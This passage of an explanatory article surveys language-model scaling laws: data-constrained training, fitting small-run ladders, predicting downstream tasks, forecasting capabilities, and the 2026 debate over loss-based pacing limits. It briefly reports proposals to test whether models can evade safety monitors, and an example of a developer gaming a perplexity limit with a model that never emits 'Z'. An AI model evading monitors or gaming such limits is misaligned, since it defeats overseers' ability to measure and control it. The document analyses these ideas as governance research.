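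All of this assumes there is enough text. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D², so a developer with 15 trillion distinct tokens runs out at about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, less than twice the budget of Llama 3 405B. A developer who wants a small, heavily used model runs out at a smaller budget. Training a 70-billion-parameter model at the 8-billion-parameter model's ratio of tokens to parameters would take about 130 trillion tokens.

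The usual remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repeated text is worth with models of up to 9 billion parameters. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, their formula replaces D with

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)), where R* ≈ 15.4.

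Four passes over a dataset are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, so the repeats are almost as good as fresh text. Forty passes are worth only about 15 times as much. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when the amount of text is fixed, it is better to use extra compute mostly for more passes and less for a larger model, until the repeats stop helping.

### Which small runs to buy

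Advice on choosing the small runs used to be based on what individual teams usually did. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected training losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to this data, each time using a family's smaller models to predict the loss of its largest.

"A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation" recommends fitting to losses recorded throughout each run, which usually predicted better than fitting to final losses alone. It also recommends leaving out losses from the first 10 billion tokens, because they are erratic. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, leaving them out cut errors from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.

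The random seed, which sets a model's starting values, can change the loss by up to about 3.5 percent, so a single unusual run can distort a fit. Choshen and colleagues advise training more sizes rather than repeating each size with several seeds, because each new size averages out some of the noise and also adds information about scale. They call five models "a safe bet", and the models can be small. Models closer to the target in size generally help, but not reliably: adding a larger Pythia model sometimes made the forecast worse. A developer with more money can train the target model itself for about 30 percent of its run and extrapolate from there. A developer with very little money can train a single model and reuse the size constants from another family. This method predicted a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from a 1-billion-parameter one to within 1 percent, but it was off by 25 percent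 when predicting the 175-billion-parameter OPT model from a 13-billion-parameter one.

The fits typically achieved an error of 4 percent at best. That is accurate enough to reject a poor design, since assuming that the large model would do no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18 percent. It is not accurate enough to choose between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose predicted losses differ by less than 4 percent. A comparison of two predictions from the same fit can be more accurate than either prediction alone, because an error that shifts both equally cancels out.

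Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, aimed for much higher precision with much smaller models. They fitted the loss formula to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 million and 134 million to check their choices, and tested the result at 268 million. At each scale they tried random configurations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and kept the best losses. With 4 configurations per scale, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy to fit. A law appeared at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only at 256.

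Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, although Lourie and colleagues judged them by predicted loss and not by the recommended split, which the 2020 count had distorted. Tuning separately for each combination of size and data halved the squared error on the test model, and decaying the learning rate cut it by 98 percent. This second result is in tension with the advice to use losses from the middle of training, before most of the decay. Lourie and colleagues found a compromise that takes little extra compute. They saved eight checkpoints from each long run and continued each one briefly with a decaying learning rate, which gave eight fully decayed losses per run.

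Small models need a lot of tuning because good settings are rare at that size. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. The number of independent directions in which the settings matter also fell, to about one in the larger models. If that number is γ, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random trials. Reaching the precision that takes 100 trials when γ is 2 would take an estimated 14 trials when γ is 1 and nearly 900 when γ is 3.

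Trials take the least compute at small model sizes, where they are most needed. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at 4 million parameters therefore takes less than half a percent of the compute of a billion-parameter run.

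Lourie and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed budget between scales. For a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes, an error in the measured loss at scale u_j changes the forecast at scale u* by that error times

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S,

where K is the number of scales, u is the logarithm of scale, ū is its average and S is the sum of the squared distances from ū. With four evenly spaced scales and a forecast one step beyond the last, an error at the largest scale carries over in full. Errors at the first and third carry over at half strength, and an error at the second has no effect. Five steps out, an error at the largest scale more than doubles. Most of the compute should therefore go into a few well-tuned runs at the top of the ladder, with many cheap runs at the bottom. They haven't yet tried this design in practice, and the derivation treats the irreducible loss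 as known.

### A comparison that depends on the floor

In practice the irreducible loss is unknown and hard to estimate from small runs. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to several independent samples of 128 runs per scale. The curves agreed near the data but separated further out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. Far enough from the data, comparing two designs by their fitted curves amounts to comparing two poor estimates of their irreducible losses.

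Lourie and colleagues ran into this when they compared two placements of the normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through a transformer in a steady range. The original transformer put them after the step that adds each block's output back to its input (post-norm). Later models put them before each block (pre-norm), a choice that took researchers nearly three years to settle on. Lourie and colleagues trained 128 pre-norm models at each of three sizes: 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. Post-norm is harder to tune, so they trained 511, 512 and 128 post-norm models at those sizes, respectively.

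Pre-norm had the lower loss for the same compute across the sizes trained. Beyond those sizes, the predicted winner depended on whether the two designs were assumed to share the same irreducible loss. If each has its own, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually reaches a lower loss, but if they share one, pre-norm stays ahead and its advantage grows. Both versions predicted the held-out models about equally well, so that test could not establish which assumption was right.

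Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the curves are most reliable. Their choice agrees with the field's earlier conclusion, but they knew that conclusion before they started. A team facing a new question could fit the same kind of data with a separate floor for each curve and choose the wrong design for its large model.

### Why tasks are harder to predict than loss

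Developers ultimately care about downstream tasks, which test abilities such as answering exam questions or writing programs. Loss averages a continuous quantity over a very large number of tokens, whereas a task score counts right and wrong answers, often on a few hundred questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

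Scoring can also turn steady progress into a jump. If an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, raising the chance of getting each one right from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95 raises the share of fully correct answers from 11 to 35 to 60 percent. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on some tasks only starts to improve once pretraining loss falls below a threshold. If every model in the ladder has a loss above that threshold, the scores are all near chance and there is no trend to extend.

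OpenAI avoided part of this problem with GPT-4 by predicting the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

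A common way to forecast benchmark accuracy is to predict an intermediate quantity first. Meta related compute to the probability that its small models gave to the correct answers in a test. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that probability to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to cover the upper part of the curve. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions and the one benchmark Meta showed, the forecast only slightly underestimated Llama 3 405B's accuracy.

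Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested a similar two-step method on eight tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with about 1 percent of the compute used for their two target models, which had 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. On four tasks, the predicted accuracy was within about 2 points of the actual accuracy for both targets. On the other four, the predictions were off by 6.9 points on average. These were often the tasks whose scores fluctuated most.

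In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. Some of these results depend on which models were tested. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second collection of models whose losses covered a narrow range, but showed a clearer trend in Gadre and colleagues' models, whose losses covered a wider range. The 39 percent is best read as the success rate of one experimental set-up, and a planner has to check each task separately.

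Average performance across many tasks is much easier to predict than performance on a single task, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama dataset, Gadre and colleagues' relative errors on individual tasks ranged from 5 to 26 percent, while their error on the average was 0.05 percent. Predicting the average still required larger experiments than predicting loss. They used runs with 1/20 of the target's compute for the average and 1/300 for loss.

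Krajewski and colleagues skip the intermediate step. After rescaling accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, they fit

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the rescaled accuracy and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays at 20. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted the larger ones. Over 12 benchmarks the average relative error was 4.7 percent, from 0.6 percent on science questions to 13 percent on a programming test. In a direct comparison on their data, the formula's error averaged 2.0 percent, against 6.4 and 6.7 percent for two versions of the two-step method, which they attribute to errors in the first step feeding into the second.

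That is good evidence that the direct formula works for short extrapolations. The held-out runs used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, whereas Bhagia and colleagues predicted models that used about a hundred times as much compute as their whole ladder. The direct fit also leaves out any run that scores less than 5 points above chance, so it can't predict when a model will start to succeed at a task.

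Loss is a reasonable way to choose between architectures, because models pretrained on the same data tend to have similar abilities at equal loss. But choosing between datasets requires testing models on the tasks themselves. Lourie, Hu and Cho took models pretrained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, and compared their scores at equal loss on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. Which dataset looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code.

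### Tracking risks across scale

Safety researchers can also use a series of small runs of increasing size to see which behaviours change fastest as models grow. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers at budgets of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs and tracked how the gaps in error between test sets changed. If the error on one set falls with compute C as C^(−p) and on another as C^(−q), their ratio changes as C^(q−p), so a small difference between the exponents can become a large gap as compute grows.

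They applied this to evaluations of AI risk, among other tests. Risks related to a model's capabilities and influence increased with scale during pretraining, while adversarial risks did not. A developer could use these trends to decide which risks to test for first in a larger model. But the largest of these runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of Llama 3 405B's compute, and the models had no safety training, which is meant to change these behaviours.

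## Scaling laws as evidence about future AI

Scaling laws help planners design a model they are about to train, but forecasters also use them to estimate what AI systems will be able to do years from now. This takes a longer chain of reasoning. Forecasters project how much compute developers will have, use the scaling law to predict the loss at that level of compute, translate that loss into a capability, and work out the year the capability should arrive.

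Each step in forecasting AI capabilities from scaling laws adds an assumption. The compute projection assumes that spending and chip production keep growing. The step from compute to loss assumes that the power law and its irreducible loss still hold at scales nobody has trained at. The step from loss to capability assumes a stable relationship between the two, although task scores are hard to predict from loss even when the training recipe is fixed. The last step assumes that a test score measures the ability the forecaster cares about, and it converts errors from the earlier steps into errors in the predicted date.

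The refitted Chinchilla constants give an example. Under the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so the size term A/N^α shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the data term shrinks at the same rate. With α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) follows

L − E ∝ C^−0.178

Halving it takes about 49 times the compute (2^(1/0.178)). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, developers would have 49 times the compute in about 2.8 years.

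That calculation assumes developers spend those years scaling up the same training recipe. In practice, they change the architecture, data and optimizer with almost every generation. A scaling law holds the recipe fixed and varies only the scale. Because successive models differ in both, the slope of a trend over time combines the effects of extra compute and better methods, and it can change whenever compute growth or progress in methods speeds up or stalls.

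### Effective compute

Forecasters often express better methods as extra compute so that they can measure both on one scale. If a new recipe reaches with budget C the loss that the old recipe would need k × C to reach, the new model's effective compute is k × C. With a scaling exponent of 0.178, a method that halved the reducible loss at a fixed budget would count as a 49-fold gain in effective compute. The conversion is sensitive to the exponent, and at 0.15 the same method would count as a gain of about 100-fold.

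The best-known historical estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To look for the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the modern components and the transformer itself gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. This was less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

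Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they varied the scale. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly with compute than the transformer's, so the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the switch from the 2020 allocation rule to Chinchilla's contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes make up 88 percent of the total.

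The size of such a gain depends on which old recipe is the reference. Transformers seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything. Much of that progress disappears if the reference is an earlier transformer. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating very far beyond them. The evidence that the gain grows with scale is much stronger.

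Growth of this kind matters for forecasts in which AI systems improve their own software while the supply of chips stays almost fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the bias with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. But if the company trained the 2026 recipe with only 10^25 FLOPs, the old recipe might match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson argues that the bias is small when companies compare recipes every few months. It is much larger in a comparison like Ho and colleagues', which covers a decade when compute budgets grew by a factor of millions.

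Estimates of progress also have to account for better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public model recipe with each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOPs. They compared the models by benchmark scores because loss is a poor guide to which dataset is better. Better data had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, while better model recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. They expect curation to matter less in large models, which have spare capacity for poor text.

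Forecasts that start from raw compute can now be badly wrong. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper and co-founded Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that McCandlish credits much of the recent gain to better algorithms. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train Llama 3 405B in 2024. In a reply on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish's statement is consistent with Anthropic using more compute for its strongest models.

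### Two ways to forecast capability

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", published by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu in 2023, infers capability from loss without using any benchmark. Suppose an ideal judge has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. The reducible loss, L − E, is the average evidence per token available to the judge, in natural-log units, so the total over K tokens is K(L − E). If that total stays small over the length of a scientific paper, the judge can't tell the model's papers from human ones, and Barnett and Besiroglu argue that the model can therefore do the work that goes into such papers. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach a loss that low.

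The compute estimate is extremely sensitive to its inputs. An ideal judge needs 2.3 nats of evidence to reach odds of 10 to 1, so for a paper of 10,000 tokens the reducible loss has to fall to 0.00023. With the refitted constants, a compute-optimal model at Chinchilla's budget has a reducible loss of 0.157, and reaching 0.00023 would take about 5 × 10^39 FLOPs. Barnett and Besiroglu used a slowdown factor to allow for human judges being much worse than ideal ones. If people need 100 times as much text, the target rises to 0.023 and the requirement drops to about 3 × 10^28 FLOPs. Even that target is much smaller than the 0.13 difference between the published and refitted values of Chinchilla's loss floor.

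The main objection is to inferring ability from imitation. Loss averages over all tokens, and the few that contain a paper's new idea barely affect the average, so a model could imitate human text very closely and still fail to produce new ideas. Conversely, a system may do useful research without being able to imitate a human author. Epoch presented its estimate as an upper bound for that reason, but the bound is so loose that it gives little help in predicting dates.

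Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested forecasting methods against past results instead. They compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores for 38 models, each starting from either training compute or release date. Two methods went straight from there to the score along an S-shaped curve. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability. One such measure was Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The other, PC-1, was the single number that best summarizes a model's scores across benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues fitted each method to older models and predicted newer ones. The typical errors for the best models of their time, in percentage points (root mean square), were:

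| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best forecasting methods used release dates as their starting point and did not use a scaling law. Release dates reflect better AI methods as well as more compute, and developers disclose them, whereas most no longer disclose compute. The ranking is uncertain because each test period had few frontier models.

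Pimpale and colleagues then used date to predict Elo, and Elo to predict scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which an agent repairs real software. For January 2026 they forecast 54 percent with a simple set-up and 87 percent with the best available tools around the model. The best public tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, from about 33 percent in the simple set-up to 62 percent. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was a little optimistic. Because the method extends an existing trend, it cannot predict when that trend will change.

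### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

Until late 2026, outsiders had very little data on the loss of leading models. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, reported as log-perplexity, another name for loss. Pachocki argues that the many techniques used in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, a single simple process, and that progress in prediction is therefore what to watch. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing would help competitors, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

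Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because it reflects better data and algorithms as well as more compute. A limit of 10^26 FLOPs would have missed most of the year's Claude models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. He also reports that Pachocki expects a burst of algorithmic breakthroughs as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

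Two days later the evaluation group METR analysed the curve, which OpenAI had made by scoring 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

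Some of the bend may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz also says OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat, but it can't explain a drop that began two years later.

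A second explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, with plenty of spare compute. gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman's remark that a model from around March 2026 brought together two years of research. If gw is right, the steep line reflects a one-time recovery, and extending it would be a mistake.

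Capability indices show no matching break in 2026, and METR has offered a hypothesis about why. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December, which suggests that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that reasons at length before answering can gain a lot on benchmarks from that skill, which a pretrained model's loss does not measure. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

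A forecaster cannot tell from these explanations how much effective compute the faster decline represents, because that depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which is unknown. For example, assume that loss starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.156 in a year, and that the exponent is 0.178, a value borrowed from web text. The fall is then equivalent to using about 3 times the compute if the irreducible loss is zero, 16 times if it is 0.5, and about 4,900 times if it is 0.7.

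### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures for pacing. The two companies measure loss on different data, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his view that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

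oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes three drawbacks Kaplan sees in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Developers can shift the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit on pretraining could also push them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

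The evidence for the first drawback is a comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
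| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Loss was still informative between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which are not reasoning models like o1 and o3. It fell by 0.028 while the score rose by 10 points. A fall of that size took about 15 months at OpenAI's old rate, but takes about two months at the rate since February 2026.

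A limit on loss alone would fail given these figures, but Pachocki did not propose one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki's post lists advances outside pretraining as a challenge, along with comparisons between companies, the weak connection to practical safety tests, and the unknown floor on loss. As an extreme example of gaming the limit, it describes a model that can never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but might still be extremely capable.

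Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep improving their algorithms under a limit and advance very quickly once it was lifted. They think further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay gives more time and developers could tighten the standard later.

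According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to the dangers and include the effects of reinforcement learning. But a capability score depends on benchmarks that become too easy, and a developer can measure it only once the model exists. Loss is easier to forecast before a large run, so the two proposals work better together than alone.

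### The sceptics' arguments and the record since

Toby Ord's 2025 essay "The Scaling Paradox" accepts the scaling laws as accurate but argues that they are unimpressive. Under the 2020 exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The figure of 49 is much smaller because it is for halving only the part of the loss above the floor. With Chinchilla's floor, no amount of compute would halve the total loss.

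Ord is right that brute scale reduces loss very little, but small reductions aren't necessarily unimportant. A fall of 0.028 in loss accompanied a 10-point rise in capability from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Progress also didn't depend on brute scale alone. The Epoch AI page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived.

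Even that acceleration is a poor basis for extrapolation. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's scores began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. The second change may reflect Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, rather than a new acceleration across the field.

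Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI scaling myths" (2024) that scaling laws predict only loss, and that no law guarantees new abilities will keep appearing as loss falls. They expected developers to run short of fresh text and to face market pressure for smaller models, and they saw almost no chance that scaling alone would produce artificial general intelligence. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around pretraining scale just as it might be "hitting a wall".

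Their point about loss and ability has held up well, as o3 and GPT-4.5 show. The pressure for smaller training budgets is at least consistent with Anthropic's disclosure. The fall in loss during 2026 is strong evidence against a lasting plateau, as Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, although pretraining at OpenAI did look stalled for almost three years. Raschka would still like to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of larger budgets from that of better training recipes.
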